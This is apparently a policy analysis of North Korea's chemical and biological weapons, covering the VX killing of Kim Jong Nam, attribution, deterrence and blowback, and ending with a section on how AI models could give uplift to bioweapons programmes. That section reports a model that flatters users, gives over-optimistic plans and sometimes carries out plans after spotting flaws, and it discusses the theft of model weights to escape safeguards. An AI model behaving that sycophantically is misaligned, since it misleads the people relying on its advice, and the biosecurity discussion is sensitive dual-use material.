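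The OPCW's Executive Council condemned the use of VX and called for those responsible to be held to account, but the OPCW's announcement (2017) did not name North Korea.

The United States formally determined on 22 February 2018 that North Korea had used chemical weapons, and published the finding on 5 March in the US State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by North Korea* (2018). The department gave no justification when the news first came out, according to PBS's *State Department determines North Korea used chemical weapons* (2018).

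Under a law of 1991, the finding required sanctions. Baker McKenzie (2018), a law firm, lists five, which were to last at least a year:

- an end to foreign aid, except for urgent humanitarian help and food;
- an end to arms sales;
- an end to financing for arms purchases;
- a ban on government credit;
- a ban on exports of goods and technology that matter to national security.

North Korea was getting almost none of these things from the United States anyway, and The Leader's *US imposes sanctions over NKorea slaying* describes the measures as largely symbolic. The US had also put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in November 2017, partly because of killings abroad. In June 2018, President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore.

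### What the killing shows about biological weapons

If the American finding is right, a government with nuclear weapons chose a banned weapon for a purpose that nuclear weapons could not serve, and the consequences were ones it could withstand. The most lasting damage was probably to its relations with Malaysia. The case also shows that the international taboo on such weapons did not stop Pyongyang, which is relevant to biological weapons too.

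The killing of Kim Jong Nam is weak evidence of interest in biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It targeted one man with an agent that chemists had discovered in the 1950s. Varriale points out that the VX may not have come from the military stockpile, since whoever planned the operation could have had a small amount made for it. An organisation that can carry out such a killing may have neither the means nor any reason to start an epidemic. An epidemic would also have far worse consequences for North Korea, because no government could settle over the deaths of thousands of its own citizens as easily as Malaysia did over the death of one foreign visitor.

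The choice of VX may be a clue to the killers' motive. Heather Nauert, the State Department's spokeswoman, called the attack a "public display of contempt" for the norms against chemical weapons, according to DW's *US: N. Korea used VX to kill Kim Jong Un half-brother* (2018). If the publicity was deliberate, the aim may have been to frighten other exiles, which a natural-looking disease would have done poorly. If North Korea had hoped to hide the cause of death, it failed, and next time it might prefer something that doctors would mistake for an ordinary illness. It might then have some interest in biological agents, but only in very small amounts.

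### The germ-warfare accusation from the Korean War

North Korea might also want a biological programme because it thinks the United States has one. It says that American aircraft spread disease over its territory in 1952. China, the Soviet Union and an international commission under Joseph Needham, a British biochemist, backed the charge. Many people found it plausible because the United States had shielded Japanese scientists from prosecution for germ-warfare experiments in China, in return for their data. Some captured American airmen confessed to the attacks but retracted their confessions after their release.

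The best archival evidence indicates that the charge was false. In 1998 the researchers Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published translations of twelve Soviet documents. In some, Soviet officials describe helping the North Koreans fake infected sites for foreign visitors. In another, from May 1953, the Soviet leadership tells Mao that the accusations were "fictitious". The documents were copied by hand and Russia has not released the originals, so a few scholars still reject them. But Wu Zhili, who ran the medical service of the Chinese forces in Korea, also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published after his death.

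If the documents are genuine, some of North Korea's leaders knew at the time that the evidence was fake, but they could still have feared a real attack later. Varriale suggests that the allegations were one reason Kim Il Sung's government thought it had to be able to respond in kind in a future war. A North Korean planner in 1964 had reason to worry about the American arsenal whatever had happened in 1952.

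North Korean museums still present the attacks as fact, and the government renews the charge when it can. In May 2015 the Pentagon admitted that it had mistakenly sent live anthrax to an American base in South Korea. North Korea accused Washington of preparing for germ warfare and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Less than two weeks after the admission, Kim Jong Un toured a plant that state media said made biological pesticides, and some outside analysts pointed out that its equipment could also be used for weapons.

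It is hard to know whether Kim believes the accusation, though he grew up with the story, unlike the officials who helped to stage the evidence. Either way, it helps him stir up hostility to the United States and gives his diplomats an answer when Washington accuses North Korea of the same thing. If he does believe that the United States has a secret arsenal, he should first want protection, such as vaccines and ways to detect an attack. From outside, that work can look much like an offensive programme. He has less need of biological weapons for retaliation, since he could threaten a nuclear response.

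### A programme that nobody closes

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Poor Toulabi cites, has warned that analysts often see a weapons programme and then look for the foreign threat that "must" have caused it. A programme may instead continue because it gives a ministry money or a group of scientists their careers. According to the Asan Institute, North Korea first turned to chemical and biological weapons when the Soviet Union would not give it nuclear ones. It has kept its other weapons since it got the bomb, and inertia could explain much of that.

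NDU Press (2018) notes that North Korea's chemical and biological programmes are smaller than its nuclear one and easier to place inside ordinary industry. A government short of money would therefore save little by closing the biological programme.

But dictators do sometimes close biological weapons programmes. Iraq shut its first biological institute in 1978, after about four years of poor management and little progress. After the 1991 war it destroyed its biological weapons but kept one important plant, which it converted to commercial production in the hope of starting again later. American inspectors found no sign of biological weapons research in Iraq after 1991. North Korea might similarly have laboratories and staff in place but be doing little weapons work.

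The American accusations suggest something more active than that, and they have grown firmer. In 2015 the State Department said its information was "not definitive" and could not support a finding that North Korea was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. By April 2024 it was using its present, much firmer wording, as Asia News Network's *North Korea can genetically engineer biological military products* (2024) reported. Even if the programme grew in those years, that would not prove Kim is interested in it, since even a neglected laboratory sometimes gets the newer equipment its scientists ask for.

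### Selling what the scientists know

North Korea sells weapons abroad, and Varriale thinks revenue is a secondary reason for it to keep a chemical programme. The nearest precedent is Syria. According to a chronology by NTI, a Washington research group, Greek authorities seized a North Korean cargo from a Syria-bound ship in November 2009 that included 14,000 protective suits and a box of reagents for detecting chemical agents. UN experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea later reported the technicians' visit of 2016 and more than 40 suspicious shipments to Syria between 2012 and 2017.

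The unconventional-weapons goods in these examples are all chemical or protective, and no comparable biological sale is publicly known. North Korea also seems to have few likely buyers. Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president who bought from North Korea, fell from power in December 2024. Russia pays North Korea for shells and soldiers, but it knows far more about biological weapons than North Korea does. Hacking brings in much more money than biological weapons sales plausibly could, with less risk of making an enemy of every government that found out.

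### How much improvement each motive needs

A programme that continues out of inertia needs no improvement. Killing individuals requires very little. North Korea did it with an old chemical agent, and Chile's military government in the 1970s may have made only laboratory quantities of a chemical weapon to kill a dissident. Using such weapons against an uprising would take larger amounts but nothing advanced, because the victims would be unprotected.

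Selling know-how would require a more advanced programme, because customers pay for methods that work and that they could not develop themselves. Fear of American germ warfare could require the most advanced programme, because a leader who believes the enemy has a secret and sophisticated one has no obvious point at which to decide that his own is good enough.

The evidence is strongest for the motives that require the least from the programme. North Korea has almost certainly killed an exile with a banned weapon, and much of what outsiders can see is consistent with institutional inertia. Its biological exports, however, are hypothetical, and Kim's private beliefs about American weapons are unknown. To the extent that regime survival and institutional habit explain the programme, they give North Korea's leaders a reason to keep it but little reason to fund major improvements.

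## Attribution, retaliation and blowback as restraints

North Korea could keep a biological weapons programme without ever using what it makes. Before ordering an attack, Kim Jong Un would have to consider whether investigators would trace it to him, what his enemies would do if they did, and whether the disease would reach North Korea. How much these risks would restrain him depends mostly on the size of the attack and how secure he feels at the time.

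### How investigators would work out who was responsible

Nearly all outbreaks are natural, so investigators have to establish that an outbreak was an attack before they can attribute it, whereas a bombing is already known to be an attack.

Investigators start much as they would with any disease, according to Pilch and Pomper. They find out who is ill, with what, where and since when, and then look for a natural way the organism could have passed from animals to people. They would be suspicious if the disease did not normally occur in the area, or if the genome matched a known weapons strain or had fewer mutations than an organism circulating in nature should have.

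These methods are better at detecting an unusual outbreak than at identifying who caused it. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from about 1950 spread around the world. Virologists concluded that it had probably been kept frozen in the intervening years, but nobody has established who had stored it, or whether it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Identifying the culprit usually takes spies, defectors, intercepted messages or a confession. Investigators traced several of North Korea's earlier attacks through the people who carried them out. One of the agents who bombed the South Korean delegation in Rangoon in 1983 confessed, as did one of the two who destroyed a South Korean airliner in 1987. In the Kim Jong Nam case, investigators also learned more from the suspects than from the poison.

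The time this takes varies enormously:

| Event | Time until officials publicly named a culprit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin nightclub bombing, 1986 | Under two weeks | Intercepted Libyan messages |
| Hack of Sony Pictures, 2014 | Under four weeks | Technical traces and intelligence |
| Sinking of the *Cheonan*, 2010 | About eight weeks | Torpedo parts from the seabed |
| Salmonella poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | About a year | A cult leader accused his own followers |
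| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Almost seven years | Laboratory forensics and police work |

The two biological cases took by far the longest, although both happened on American soil, where investigators could move freely. In Oregon, 751 people fell ill, and health officials at first blamed careless food handlers. After the anthrax letters, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong man. It then named an army scientist who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. A government would put more effort into investigating an attack that killed thousands, but it would also have to investigate a closed country instead of its own.

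Investigators sometimes never establish what caused an outbreak. Pilch and Pomper describe an outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease that rodents carry, among German and Soviet troops at Stalingrad in 1942. Most specialists think the war ruined the harvest and caused a surge in infected rodents, but some former Soviet weapons scientists have blamed a Soviet attack. Modern science has not settled the origin of COVID-19 either. By 2025 American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they still disagreed about whether it came from nature or from a laboratory accident.

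International bodies could do more to make an attribution credible than to make it fast. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged biological attacks but has no permanent team of inspectors. When UN inspectors investigated the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, they reported in under four weeks, but their mandate allowed them to say only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who.

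### Tracing engineered organisms

Researchers are also trying to trace genetic engineering to its designers. Laboratories reuse favourite pieces of DNA and join them in characteristic ways, so a computer model trained on many designs can help predict where a new one came from. In an international contest in 2020, teams trained models on tens of thousands of DNA constructs from more than a thousand laboratories. The best models ranked the right laboratory first about 80% of the time and in their top ten about 95% of the time. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has separately funded tools to detect whether an organism has been engineered.

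Attributing the contest's constructs was much easier than attributing a real attack would be. All of them came from a public repository to which the laboratories had sent their work under their own names. A secret military laboratory does not contribute to such a repository, so a model would have little to compare its work with. The method also does not work on an organism that nobody has engineered. For now it could give investigators a lead or help to clear an innocent laboratory, but its ranked list of guesses would not be enough evidence for a president to go to war.

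### Whether a short list of suspects is enough

A country can sometimes attribute an attack without a perfect forensic trail. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, asked whether a state could attack anonymously by giving a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group. They looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind past terrorist attacks. Investigators had done so for 73% of high-casualty attacks, according to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. The figure was 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally.

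Once the group is known, they argue, its sponsor is easy to identify, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. Pakistan was the only sponsoring country that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The victim would not wait for courtroom proof before retaliating. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* repeats their example of a Hezbollah bomb in Israel, after which Israeli leaders would hardly let "lingering doubts about sponsorship" stop them from striking Iran.

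Some of this argument applies to biological weapons. South Korea is the kind of ally it concerns, and the State Department currently accuses only North Korea and Russia of running offensive biological programmes. If it were clear that someone had attacked Seoul with a biological weapon, most people would immediately suspect North Korea.

But the 97% is the success rate for events that everybody already knew were attacks. A biological attack that doctors mistook for a natural outbreak would not be in the data. Pilch and Pomper also think nearly every country has the basic ingredients of a biological weapon, which would make the list of capable states much longer than the list of accused ones. A natural origin is also always a possible explanation, and usually the leading one.

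The political background strongly affects how likely an outbreak is to be judged an attack. Suppose that one in a hundred unusual outbreaks in South Korea is an attack, and that investigators find evidence 50 times as likely after an attack as in a natural outbreak. The chance that this outbreak was an attack rises to only about one in three. If it began during a military crisis, when analysts already put the chance of an attack at one in five, the same evidence would raise their estimate to 93%.

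North Korea would find it harder to escape blame for a biological attack in a crisis than in a quiet year. It might also be blamed for something it did not do. Indian authorities at first suspected terrorism when plague broke out in western India in 1994, and Pilch and Pomper worry that a nuclear-armed government could make a similar mistake and retaliate. Sagan (2000) points out in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that a third party might even stage a biological attack to get the United States to punish that party's enemy.

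Attribution is a weaker restraint on a government that expects to be falsely blamed, because it has less to gain from behaving well if it will be accused anyway. But it would still be much worse off if it were guilty, because American and South Korean intelligence might find real evidence.

Even correct attribution may come too late to bring severe punishment. American aircraft bombed Libya ten days after the Berlin nightclub bombing, which killed three people. The bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 killed 270, but prosecutors took almost three years to charge two Libyans, and the response was sanctions. The cases differ in other ways, but it is easier to order an air raid soon after an attack than three years later.

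### What Washington and Seoul have threatened

The United States has given up biological and chemical weapons, so it cannot answer a biological attack in kind. Since the 1990s it has followed a policy of "calculated ambiguity", deliberately not saying whether it would respond with nuclear weapons.

The usual evidence that threats of retaliation deter chemical and biological attacks is the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq did not use them. Iraqi officials later said they had feared nuclear retaliation. Sagan is not convinced, because those officials had reasons to present Iraq as the victim of a nuclear threat. The same letter also warned against terrorism and against destroying Kuwait's oil installations, yet Saddam ordered terrorist attacks and Iraqi forces set fire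 to the oil fields. Bush and his advisers had privately decided in December 1990 not to respond to a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. They later said so in their memoirs, which probably made it harder for their successors to bluff.

The Obama administration narrowed the policy in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic public statement of what American nuclear weapons are for. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that met their treaty obligations. If such a state used chemical or biological weapons, it would instead face "a devastating conventional military response", Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. Gates could think of no chemical attack bad enough to justify a nuclear response. But the administration was less sure about biological weapons,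 and reserved the right to change the promise if they became more dangerous, according to Arms Control Today's *Obama’s NPR*.

None of this protected North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. For such states, the 2010 review kept a "narrow range of contingencies" in which US nuclear weapons might still deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack.

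The first Trump administration used broader language in 2018. It said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but these could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, for example on American or allied civilians. The Biden administration kept that possibility open in its 2022 review. According to SpaceWar, a senior defence official told reporters that the strategy also covered "high-consequence attacks of a strategic nature that use non-nuclear means".

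The 2022 review also contains the best-known American threat to Pyongyang, quoted in FAS's *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, that a nuclear attack "will result in the end of that regime". The reviews make no such threat about biological attacks, so Kim has to guess how the United States would respond to one.

He will probably have to keep guessing. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new posture review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August, Colby and Admiral Correll confirmed that the policy would stay the same, although the Pentagon wants more small nuclear weapons to carry it out (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026).

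South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but its threat of retaliation is in some ways more specific. After North Korea's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016, Seoul announced a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, under which it would fire large numbers of conventional missiles at the North's leaders and command centres. The plan is the last part of a "three-axis" system that also includes pre-emptive strikes and missile defence. Seoul presents the system as a response to nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes biological weapons. In October 2024 it paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a missile for destroying deep bunkers, with a warhead reported to weigh about eight tons.

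South Korea's plan threatens the people who would order a biological attack, so it bears directly on regime security. But carrying out the plan in full could trigger the automatic strike provided for in North Korea's nuclear law and start a nuclear war.

### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that making the threat might push a president into carrying it out. He lists five things that affect whether an enemy believes a threat: the interests at stake, the harm the enemy's counter-retaliation would do, the leader's reputation for toughness, the legitimacy of the response, and the embarrassment of not following through. A new threat significantly changes only the last of these. It becomes believable because the president would look weak if he did nothing.

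If deterrence then fails, the president faces pressure to use nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. In his best example, from 1962, President Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union in vague terms against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said the month before "that we don't care", but that after his warnings he had to do something.

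Sagan thinks ambiguity about nuclear retaliation, which is meant to leave a president room to back out, fails in practice because officials keep saying too much. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, which was not the policy. Sagan would replace the nuclear threat with a firmer promise of prompt and devastating conventional retaliation.

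His argument is persuasive about Iraq or Libya, which had no nuclear weapons. It is weaker for North Korea, because Kim may doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear strike on Seoul or Los Angeles to punish him for an outbreak. Such counter-retaliation is the second item on Sagan's own list. Colby seems to share the concern. He wants smaller nuclear options because, as he said in August, political leaders might refuse to use large ones when the time came.

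The two problems can make each other worse. A president who worries that North Korea doubts his threat has a reason to make it more explicit, which would commit him more firmly to carrying it out. Sagan's remedy helps less here than it would have against Iraq, because a conventional campaign that threatened Kim's rule could also lead to nuclear war.

Still, Kim could not rely on American or South Korean restraint after an attack that killed tens of thousands of people. The United States overthrew the Taliban within about three months of the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000. A president would be far more careful with North Korea because, unlike the Taliban, it has nuclear weapons. But the president would have many options short of a nuclear strike, including a blockade and attacks on military bases, and some of them could bring down the regime.

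### Why small attacks and large ones come out differently

Glenn Snyder's deterrence calculation, which Sagan also uses, multiplies the penalty by the chance of suffering it. For a covert attack, that chance is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that the victim then punishes the attacker.

Suppose a covert attack is worth 1 unit to North Korea. If the penalty is the end of the regime, a loss of 100 units, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of being both identified and punished is below 1%. That chance can be as high as 50% if the penalty is sanctions that do 2 units of harm.

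| | Small covert killing | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 10 |
| Penalty | 2 | 100 |
| Chance of identification | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of punishment if identified | 50% | 60% |
| Joint chance | 40% | 24% |
| Expected cost | 0.8 | 24 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that secrecy matters less than one might expect. North Korea is twice as likely to be found out after the small killing as after the mass attack, yet the killing still leaves it better off. The mass attack brings ten times the benefit but leaves it far worse off, because the penalty is so much larger. This fits North Korea's behaviour fairly well. It has repeatedly done things that were bound to draw suspicion, but only at a scale where it could tolerate the response.

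A government could try to exploit this by keeping an attack small enough to avoid triggering great punishment. Sagan lists this as one way deterrence can fail, but adds that whether the attempt would work "is another matter". There is good reason to doubt that it would work with disease, because the attacker cannot be sure how many people will fall ill.

Suppose the small attack in the table has a 10% chance of getting out of control and bringing the regime-ending penalty. Its expected penalty rises from 0.8 to 4.7, nearly five times the attack's value. A chance of about half a percent would cancel the gain. A bullet or a dose of nerve agent carries much less of this risk, so the calculation that favours small covert killings does not favour using a contagious disease for them. A toxin or a non-contagious agent used on one person would carry a risk closer to that of nerve agent.

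All of this assumes that Kim correctly estimates the chance of being identified. Officials are often afraid to bring dictators bad news, and a security chief who wants to please Kim might tell him that nobody would ever know. If Kim believed that the risk was half a percent when it was 20%, attribution would help others punish him but would not have deterred him. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, Lieber and Press want officials to emphasise their ability to identify the guilty. That seems sensible for biological attacks too, as long as officials don't exaggerate what investigators can do, since such claims may lose credibility at the first disputed outbreak.

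### Blowback and the lesson of COVID-19

Blowback depends mainly on whether the agent is contagious. The harm from a non-contagious agent is largely limited to the people exposed to it. The attacker still risks accidents, like the Soviet one at Sverdlovsk, and harm to its own troops if they enter a contaminated area. But it does not have to fear an epidemic at home, so blowback is a fairly weak restraint on these weapons.

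A contagious agent can spread to people the attacker did not mean to harm. Japan is the only state to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war. In 1941 it attacked the Chinese city of Changteh, apparently with cholera. According to Pilch and Pomper, the disease then infected almost 10,000 of Japan's own soldiers and killed 1,700 of them.

North Korea's leaders treated COVID-19 as a serious threat, closing the border in January 2020, within weeks of the first reports of a new virus in Wuhan. Recorded trade with China, which accounts for nearly all of the country's foreign trade, fell by about 80% that year. The government ordered border guards to shoot people who came too close to the border. In September, soldiers killed a South Korean official they found drifting at sea and burned either his body or whatever he was floating on, apparently for fear of infection. Most foreign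 diplomats and aid workers eventually left the country.

The government reported no COVID-19 cases until 12 May 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. Kim called the outbreak the greatest turmoil since the country's founding. State media reported about 4.8 million cases of fever but only 74 deaths, an implausibly low toll for an unvaccinated and poorly nourished population. Kim declared victory in August, and his sister, Kim Yo Jong, said he had also had a high fever.

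North Korea's leadership accepted an economic collapse to keep COVID-19 out, so it clearly fears epidemics. It had good reason to, because the country's hospitals lack basic drugs and sometimes electricity. Yet in 2021 it turned down about three million doses of vaccine from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme. The border closure also helped the government suppress smuggling and private trade, which it had wanted to do for years, so fear of disease may not fully explain the closure.

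The 2022 outbreak was also a small test of Pilch and Pomper's earlier warning that Pyongyang, after decades of accusing the United States of germ warfare, would probably treat a natural outbreak as an attack until somebody proved otherwise. The authorities traced the first infections to "alien things" near the southern border, and Kim Yo Jong accused South Korean activists of sending the virus over on balloons with their leaflets. She threatened deadly retaliation, but none followed. In this case, North Korea evidently could make a loud accusation without feeling that it had to act on it, and so avoided the commitment trap.

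### Isolation, indifference and the neighbours

Some people think North Korea would worry about blowback much less than other states. In *Cultivating Catastrophe*, du Plessis (2017) argues that the regime values its own survival above its people's lives, so it can tolerate the risk that biological weapons would harm its own population. She also thinks the weapons' unpredictability suits a government that wants to seem dangerous and hard to read. Her essay is an opinion piece from before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the famine of the 1990s gives its central claim some support. The famine killed at least several hundred thousand people, and the government survived without changing its basic policies.

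North Korea's isolation might also give it a better chance than any other government of keeping out an epidemic it started abroad. Few people enter or leave, the police control travel between provinces, and the state can lock down a city overnight.

Famine and infection threaten rulers differently. The elite in Pyongyang had enough to eat during the 1990s, whereas the 2022 COVID-19 outbreak spread through the capital and apparently reached Kim. Disease could also spread easily through the army, on which his rule depends, because soldiers live in crowded barracks. Isolation delayed COVID-19 for a long time, but it did enormous harm and eventually failed. Sealing the border shortly before an outbreak began elsewhere would also draw suspicion to the government.

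The risk of disease spreading to its neighbours gives North Korea another reason for caution. A contagious disease in South Korea would probably reach China within days, because so many people travel between the two. China supplies most of North Korea's oil, and cutting it off could do more damage than any new US sanctions. Russia, North Korea's other important partner, also shares a short border with it.

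Russia and China have often shielded North Korea after its smaller offences. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. They could hardly do this if their own citizens were dying. A contagious agent therefore exposes North Koreans to disease and also makes severe punishment more likely, because it harms people in the countries that protect the regime. A non-contagious attack in South Korea or Japan would probably anger Russia and China much less.

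### A regime that expects to fall

These restraints all depend on Kim believing he has a future to protect. If he believed he was about to lose everything, he would have little reason to care whether investigators identified him or whether an epidemic reached Pyongyang after his death.

The threshold calculation shows why the threat of retaliation can stop deterring a leader. It should deter him only to the extent that an attack raises his chance of being destroyed. If he is otherwise safe, an attack that makes retaliation certain carries an expected loss of the full 100 units. If he thinks he has a 90% chance of falling anyway, the expected loss from the same attack is only 10. At 99% it is 1, so the covert attack worth 1 unit breaks even although everyone will know who did it.

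Du Plessis calls biological weapons a last resort that makes sense for "a crumbling power". A dying regime might want revenge, or might hope that even a late threat to spread disease would stop an invasion. It would also have nuclear weapons, which act at once, and its law already provides for their use in this situation. Biological weapons would matter mainly if the warheads had been destroyed or could not be launched, and even then they would probably act too slowly to save the leadership.

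The more realistic danger may be that Kim wrongly believes his regime is about to fall. In a limited war, he might mistake an American strike on his command posts for the start of an invasion. Sagan argues that nuclear threats make this worse, because a leader who fears sudden death has reason to give officers in the field authority over his weapons, with orders to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. Those officers might then act on a false report. South Korea's plan to strike North Korea's leadership could have the same effect, even though its missiles are conventional.

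For the same reason, threatening to remove a regime deters it only while it believes that holding back will keep it in power. In January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that the United States aimed to liberate Kuwait, but that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American aim would also become "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime". Saddam could stay in power by not using them. In a war to reunify Korea, the allies could not make Kim the same offer.

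North Korea's adversaries could threaten Kim's officers with prosecution. In December 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush and his advisers decided to warn that they would hold Iraqi divisional commanders responsible for chemical attacks and try them for war crimes. A similar warning could deter a colonel ordered to carry out a biological attack, since he might expect to have a future after the war even if Kim does not.

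## What AI would change in the calculation

North Korea would have much the same enemies and fears with AI as without it, but AI might make a biological programme cheaper to improve and less dependent on a few rare specialists. That could matter to a government that has had little reason to invest in one. The expansion of the Soviet biological programme in the 1970s suggests that a new technology can create demand for such work if someone influential believes in it. How much AI could help depends heavily on who is using it.

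### What beginners gain

The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that imitate the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The main test was whether people finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

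This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

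Incorrect advice from the models, and not only a lack of hands-on skill, may have held back the trial's participants. RAND and the biosecurity research group SecureBio analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Models that make fewer mistakes might therefore help beginners more, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in the trial.

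If the State Department is right, however, North Korea already has staff who can do modern genetic engineering. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of a model than beginners, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. The trial also provided a working laboratory and materials, which a beginner would lack but a state programme would already have.

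### What trained staff gain

Most of the evidence about trained staff comes from the companies that make the models. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

In one test, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with doctorates with someone skilled at using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. The judges estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

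With only three pairs on each side, one unusually good biologist could explain much of the ranking. The pairs also only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory. But if the result holds up, it is more relevant to North Korea than the trial of beginners. North Korea has trained biologists, but they have much less contact with foreign colleagues than most scientists do and presumably have gaps in their knowledge. A model that let a competent biologist do part of a missing specialist's work might help North Korea more than Russia, which has many more specialists.

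The model's weaknesses might also do more harm in North Korea than elsewhere. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 tended to go along with whatever users proposed, gave over-optimistic plans until they objected, and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. A confident scientist can push back, but North Korean officials may be afraid to bring Kim Jong Un bad news, so an over-optimistic plan could reach him unchallenged.

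Trained people seem to be looking for this kind of help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

### How developers' thresholds treat states

Developers decide how much protection a model needs partly by asking whether it has crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons:

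- **CB-1:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

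North Korea's programme fits neither threshold well. Its staff are presumably trained beyond the level CB-1 describes, and it could want to improve known kinds of weapon, which CB-2 does not cover. A model could therefore help it considerably without crossing CB-2. An earlier wording of CB-2 was closer to North Korea's position because it referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic replaced this with the wording about world-leading specialists and calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

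OpenAI uses similar thresholds. In its 2025 framework, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and "Critical" includes helping experts create dangerous new ones. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only, and rated it High. It has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9% of the questions and got 78% right, while Astra refused 29% and got 63% right. At least part of Astra's lower score therefore seems to come from refusing to answer rather than from knowing less.

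Outsiders have trouble checking these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the evidence on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on exercises with human participants, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes other tests that OpenAI has since tried on GPT-6.2. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that scientists had not yet published. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. Tests like these are closer to what a working scientist would want from a model, so they should be more informative about states than tests on beginners are.

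Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. But it does not currently judge that such states are making this a priority, so its view of the risk depends partly on a judgment about their intent.

### Whether practical know-how still stands in the way

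Sceptics of AI warnings often argue that written instructions leave out the hardest part of making biological weapons. Many laboratory skills, known as tacit knowledge, can be learned only through practice, usually alongside someone who already has them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who took part in the debate over Baum's proposal, compared past programmes in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and concluded that much of the know-how belongs to teams. A programme does well when its managers keep the teams together and let them share what they learn. Secrecy makes this harder because it divides people into units that aren't allowed to talk to each other.

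Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. They also asked three 2024 models about a demanding virus procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

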